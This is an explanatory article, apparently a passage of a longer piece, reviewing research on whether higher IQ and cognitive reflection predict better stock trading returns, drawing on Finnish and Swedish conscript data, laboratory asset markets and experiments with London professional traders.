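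In the first period, a person with a blue ball should expect a dividend of 0.75 × 150 + 0.25 × 50 = 125. The nine later dividends should average 100 each, so the share seems to be worth 1,025. But anyone who could see all eight balls would know the dividend for certain. If it is 150, the share is worth 1,050, and the price should move there as people trade on what they know. Someone who correctly calculates 1,025 and sells at 1,040 then loses 10, because they ignored what they could infer from the price about the other people's balls.

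Traders can also profit by guessing what others will pay. In the 1930s the economist John Maynard Keynes compared professional investment to a newspaper contest in which readers choose the prettiest faces from a hundred photographs, and whoever comes closest to the average choice wins. Contestants do best by picking the faces they expect others to pick, not necessarily the ones they find prettiest.

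### Which shares the top scorers bought

*Do Smart Investors Outperform Dumb Investors?* (Grinblatt, Keloharju and Linnainmaa, 2009) matched scores from the Finnish conscript test with the share trades of Finnish households from January 1995 to November 2002. The sample was 87,914 men who had traded at least once. Half made five trades or fewer in that period, and half had portfolios worth less than about €2,800.

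These men were already a selected group. CFA Institute's *IQ and Stock Market Participation (Digest Summary)* (2012) reports that 10% of the lowest-scoring men took part in the stock market, compared with 47% of the highest-scoring. Men in stanines 1 to 4 made up 41% of those tested but only 24% of the traders, so the economists combined them into one below-average group.

For each of about 2,000 trading days, the economists compared the returns on shares that men with different scores had bought two days earlier. Every purchase counted equally, so if a group had made 420 purchases of Nokia and 87 of the airline Finnair, Nokia's return would count almost five times as much. They adjusted the comparison for the men's age, wealth and trading frequency, and for the size, risk and past returns of the companies.

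Shares bought by men in the top IQ stanine, about 4% of the population, returned 0.044 percentage points a day more than shares bought by the below-average group. Over 250 trading days that adds up to about 11 percentage points, with a margin of error from about 2 to 20. The daily advantage over the below-average group grew with the score, from 0.012 points in stanine 5 to 0.024 in stanine 7 and 0.041 in stanine 8.

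Sales predicted almost nothing. Grinblatt and colleagues suggest that good news is easier to act on than bad news. Anyone who expects a share to rise can buy it, but someone who expects it to fall can sell it only if he owns it or can borrow it. People also sell for reasons unrelated to the company, such as needing money.

### From 11% a year to half a percent

The 11% is calculated as if the advantage on the second day after a purchase were repeated every day of the year. For any one purchase, the advantage shrinks quickly.

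| Trading days after the purchase | Extra return per day | Extra return over the period |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.045% | 0.05% |
| 2 | 0.044% | 0.04% |
| 3 to 5 | 0.033% | 0.10% |
| 6 to 21 | 0.016% | 0.26% |
| 22 to 63 | 0.005%, not significant | Possibly none |

The daily advantage was largest at the start, but more than half of the total came in the second to fourth weeks, because that period had more days. Over the first 21 days, the extra return added up to about 0.44%. Grinblatt and colleagues estimate a gain of about 0.5% a year for someone who buys once a year. The median portfolio in the top stanine was worth €3,510, so a man who bought all of it at once would have gained about €15 extra.

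To earn 11%, an investor would have had to sell everything each day, buy what the top scorers had bought two days earlier, and bet against what the below-average group had bought. Trading costs would have far exceeded the gain. In Helsinki the spread, which is the gap between the lowest price sellers ask for a share and the highest price buyers offer, averaged 0.97% of the price when investors traded immediately. Buying a share and selling it the next day therefore cost about 22 times the daily gain of 0.044%.

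The spread was also larger than the whole 0.44%, so the top scorers could not have profited by buying their picks and quickly reselling them. The picks were useful to men who were going to buy shares anyway.

The advantage may have come from hearing news earlier or from understanding it better. Grinblatt and colleagues found no sign that the gains clustered around companies' earnings announcements, which makes leaked results less likely to explain it. Prices caught up within about a month, as expected in a nearly efficient market.

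### Whole portfolios in a boom and a crash

Grinblatt, Keloharju and Linnainmaa (2011), in *IQ and Stock Market Trading*, calculated the returns on whole portfolios, because how a man's savings grow depends on everything he owns, not only on what he has just bought. The top stanine's portfolios earned an average of 14.84% a year, 2.2 percentage points more than those of the below-average group, and did better on 53% of days. If scores made no difference, a difference this large would arise by chance about 8% of the time, so the evidence for it is suggestive but not strong.

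Greater wealth doesn't seem to explain the gap. When the economists divided the men into fifths by the value of their shares, the gap was between 1.5 and 2.7 points in each of the four richest fifths and 0.35 points in the poorest. Risk doesn't seem to explain it either, since the portfolios of high and low scorers were about equally sensitive to the usual risk factors.

The gap grew to 4.9 points when the calculation also accounted for when men were in the market. Suppose shares return 30% in one year and −20% in the next. If 100 men in one group own shares in both years, the group's average is 5% a year. If another group has 50 owners in the good year and 150 in the bad one, its average is (50 × 30 − 150 × 20) / 200 = −7.5%, even if everyone owns the same shares.

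Something like this happened in Finland, where technology shares soared in the late 1990s and crashed after 2000. Men with above-average scores bought their first technology shares in large numbers until the second half of 1999. After that, and for most of 2000 and 2001, men with below-average scores were the most likely to buy their first.

The published version, *IQ, trading behavior, and performance* (2012), also concludes that high scorers are better at timing the market. CBS News' *Being smarter means a better investing experience* gives the paper's figures as 2.2 and 4.9 points, the same as in the earlier draft.

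The 2.7 points that timing adds come largely from one boom and one crash. The statistical test treats each day as separate evidence, but the men's decisions to enter the market were spread over a single rise and fall. If the crash had come before the boom, latecomers would have done well whatever their scores. The results for single purchases were similar in the early and late parts of the period and did not change when the economists left out Nokia, so they depend less on these events.

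### Whether high scorers beat the index

The economists compared high scorers with other investors, not with an index, which tracks the average return of the whole market. Figures in the 2009 draft allow a rough comparison with an index.

| | Average return a year |
|---|---|
| Helsinki index, each company weighted by its full value | 24.6% |
| Top stanine's portfolios | 14.8% |
| Below-average group's portfolios | 12.6% |
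| Helsinki index, no company above 10% | 12.4% |

The full index did so well mostly because Nokia made up a very large part of it. To match it, an investor would have had to put a large share of his savings into one company. Its returns were also much more volatile than those of the capped index (a standard deviation of 34.6% against 23.5%), which is closer to what a cautious investor would have held. The top scorers beat the capped index by 2.4 points, and the below-average group roughly matched it.

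That is weak evidence that the top scorers beat the market. The portfolio returns include dividends, so if the index figures leave them out, some or all of the 2.4 points would disappear. The averages also weight every man equally, however little he had invested. The safest conclusion is that high scorers did better than low scorers, while their lead over an index depends on the index chosen.

### Fewer mistakes

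Investors can gain by avoiding mistakes, even if they know nothing that others don't. Many people sell shares that have gone up and hang on to those that have gone down, a habit called the disposition effect. It raises their tax bill, because they pay tax on the gains and don't deduct the losses. In Finland, investors could deduct losses without limit.

Grinblatt and colleagues estimated how likely a man is to sell a share that has lost more than 30% since he bought it, when he is selling either that share or another and has no other reason to prefer one. The chance is 20% for men in the lowest IQ stanine and 29% for men in the highest. It would be 50% without the disposition effect, the tendency to sell winning shares and keep losing ones, so even the top scorers showed most of the effect seen in the lowest scorers. Top scorers were also more likely than low scorers to sell big losers in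 December, when people sell at a loss to reduce their tax. The 2.2-point gap in returns is before tax, so the gap after tax was probably larger.

High scorers were less inclined to follow other investors when they bought. More than 20% of the top scorers' purchases were on days when the share had hit its lowest price for a month, compared with about 16% of low scorers' purchases. Low scorers also tended to buy what other private investors had been buying the week before.

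When top scorers traded immediately, they did so when the spread was narrow, which saved them 0.021% on purchases and 0.037% on sales relative to the below-average group. In the 2009 draft, the men who had traded most saved 0.066% on purchases and 0.053% on sales relative to men who had not traded before. Practice, or whatever makes people trade often, seems to matter more here than IQ.

Men in the top stanine replaced on average 6.5% of their portfolio each month, or about 78% a year. At that rate, better picks, worth 0.44% per purchase, would add roughly 0.34 points a year, and narrower spreads about 0.05. Together that is less than a fifth of the 2.2-point gap. The rest may come from the shares the men kept, including winners they didn't sell too early, or partly from chance.

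IQ also seems to influence which mutual funds investors pick and avoid, according to *IQ and Mutual Fund Choice* (2018), and CBS News says that high scorers buy cheaper index funds. Lower fees save an investor money every year, regardless of what other investors know.

### Shares and savings accounts in Sweden

Bastani, Karlsson and Waldenström (2023), in *The Different Returns to Cognitive Ability in the Labor and Capital Markets*, linked Swedish conscripts' test scores to the returns on their savings from 2005 to 2007. Among 382,690 men who owned listed shares, each extra standard deviation of ability was associated with an annual return 0.83 percentage points higher. The average return was 15.3% a year.

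In Finland, the top stanine and the below-average group of traders were about three standard deviations apart in ability. At the Swedish rate, that difference corresponds to a gap of about 2.5 points, close to the Finnish gap of 2.2. This agreement makes it less likely that the Finnish gap was due to chance or the technology boom.

The link is very weak for any one investor. Returns on shares had a standard deviation of 39.9 points, so 0.83 points corresponds to a correlation of about 0.02. Of two random shareholders, the one with the higher score would have had the higher return about 51% of the time. Over three years, luck outweighs everything else, as it does on a single question in a forecasting tournament. If luck were independent from one three-year period to the next, averaging ten periods would raise the correlation to only about 0.07.

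Ability was more closely related to the interest men earned on bank deposits, with a correlation of about 0.08. Savers can find an account that pays interest by comparing terms, without having to outguess other savers. Men with higher scores may also have had larger balances that qualified for better rates.

Among men, one extra standard deviation of ability was associated with about 60% more income from capital and about 20% more earnings from work. A return of 16.1% instead of 15.3% accounts for only a small part of that 60%, so most of it must come from owning more capital.

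Whether a man owned shares at all probably mattered much more than how well he picked them. In those three years, listed shares returned about 14 points a year more than bank deposits, while an extra standard deviation of ability added less than one point. The comparison overstates the advantage of shares because the period ended before the 2008 crash. But shares have tended to do better than deposits over long periods, and in Finland the highest scorers were almost five times as likely as the lowest to own any.

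### Trading in the laboratory

In laboratory markets, researchers can study which abilities help people trade because they know exactly what a share is worth and can test everyone who trades it. They can't identify these abilities from real portfolios.

Corgnet, Desantis and Porter (2018), in *What Makes a Good Trader?*, identify three abilities that affect trading performance: fluid intelligence, cognitive reflection (resisting a tempting wrong answer) and theory of mind (working out what other people know or intend). They found that cognitive reflection and theory of mind reinforce each other. A trader who realises that someone else's order contains information benefits only if he can also work out what it implies.

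In the market with the coloured balls, a trader who sees a red ball puts the odds of a high dividend at 1 to 3. Another trader then bids eagerly for the share. The first trader uses theory of mind to infer that the bidder has probably seen a blue ball, cognitive reflection to avoid clinging to the first impression, and fluid intelligence to calculate the new odds. If the bidder's ball is certainly blue, the odds triple to 1 to 1, and the chance of a high dividend rises from 25% to 50%. A trader who lacks any of the three abilities may go on selling at too low a price.

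Miklánek and Zajíček (2020), in *Personal Traits and Trading in an Experimental Asset Market*, analysed 177 people, mostly students in Prague, who traded shares in ten markets. Each share paid an average of 5 per period, and the organisers bought it back at the end for 100. Cash earned 5% interest, so a share was always worth 100, and the organisers told participants this in the instructions. Yet after the third period the average price was above 100 in every market.

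Paying more than 100 makes sense only if one can resell the share to someone willing to pay even more. Before the market opened, the researchers measured people's taste for such bets by offering them, at various prices, a worthless asset that they might not be able to resell to the next person. Each additional price at which someone was willing to buy was associated with about 3% less profit in the later market, and each additional right answer on the three original cognitive reflection questions with about 6.5% more. Overconfidence and attitudes to risk did not reliably predict profits.

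Other experiments also link cognitive reflection with profit. Noussair, Tucker and Xu's *Futures markets, cognitive ability, and mispricing in experimental asset markets* found that people with higher scores earned more and tended to sell in an overpriced futures market. Corgnet, Hernán-González and colleagues found that low scorers earned less and bought shares priced above their true value. Miklánek and Zajíček's review of earlier experiments, some of which used Raven's matrices, also concludes that people with higher cognitive skills earn more.

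Every Prague market began with the same cash and shares per person and paid the same dividends. Total winnings were therefore fixed, and high scorers did well at the expense of the others. Teaching everybody to answer the reflection questions correctly might have brought prices closer to 100, but it could not have raised the average profit.

### Professional traders

Students may be poor stand-ins for people who trade for a living. Angrisani and colleagues recruited 56 traders and portfolio managers in London for their market with the coloured balls. Participants won £235 on average, so they had a reason to try. They also took two cognitive ability tests, one with 18 of the hardest Raven's matrices and the other with seven cognitive reflection questions.

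After the market, the traders played a guessing game in their groups of eight. Each person picked a number from 0 to 100, and the one closest to two thirds of the group's average won £5. If the others choose at random, their average is about 50, so the best answer is about 32 (slightly less than two thirds of 50, because the player's own number counts in the average). If the others have all worked that out, the best answer is about 21. Repeating this reasoning indefinitely leads to 0. A low number therefore suggests that the player has thought several steps ahead and expects the others to have done the same.

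Traders' guesses in the guessing game predicted their profits, but their cognitive test scores did not do so reliably. Traders who guessed 10 points lower earned about 4% more. Among the 41 whose guesses fitted a clear number of reasoning steps, those who used at least four steps earned 31% more than those who used none. The extra profit came from the skill Keynes described, buying at lower prices than they sold at, and not from collecting more dividends.

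The researchers ran the same experiment with 56 students and found the opposite. An extra standard deviation on Raven's matrices was associated with 8% to 9% more profit, while guessing game scores predicted profit less strongly and not always significantly. Angrisani and colleagues conclude that IQ drives trading success among students but not among professionals, and suggest that firms should test applicants for strategic thinking.

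The contrast between professionals and students is less clear than that. Among the professionals, an extra standard deviation on the matrices was associated with 5% to 6% more profit. This was not statistically significant, but it was more than half the figure for students, and the gap between the two figures is smaller than the margin of error. Strategic thinking probably matters among professionals, but the study can't rule out that IQ matters about as much for them as for students. The traders also played the guessing game after 25 minutes of trading with the same seven people, so a low guess may partly reflect what they had learned about the others.

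The professionals were not clearly better than the students at the cognitive tests. They solved fewer matrices, 8.7 against 9.8. They answered slightly more cognitive reflection questions correctly, 5.1 against 4.6, but that difference could be due to chance. In the game, however, they guessed much lower, 23 against 38 on average. In another version of the game, each person filled in all eight numbers alone, so only someone who could follow the argument to 0 was sure to win. Eleven professionals and ten students solved it. The two groups were about equally good at the logic, so the professionals probably guessed lower in the group game because they expected more of their opponents.

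Later, 36 of the professionals took a test of theory of mind, in which people look at photographs of eyes and judge what each person is thinking or feeling. Those who did well tended to guess lower in the guessing game, but the test's correlation with profit was only 0.18 and not statistically significant. With so few people, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.5, so the result doesn't support or contradict the laboratory finding that theory of mind helps traders.
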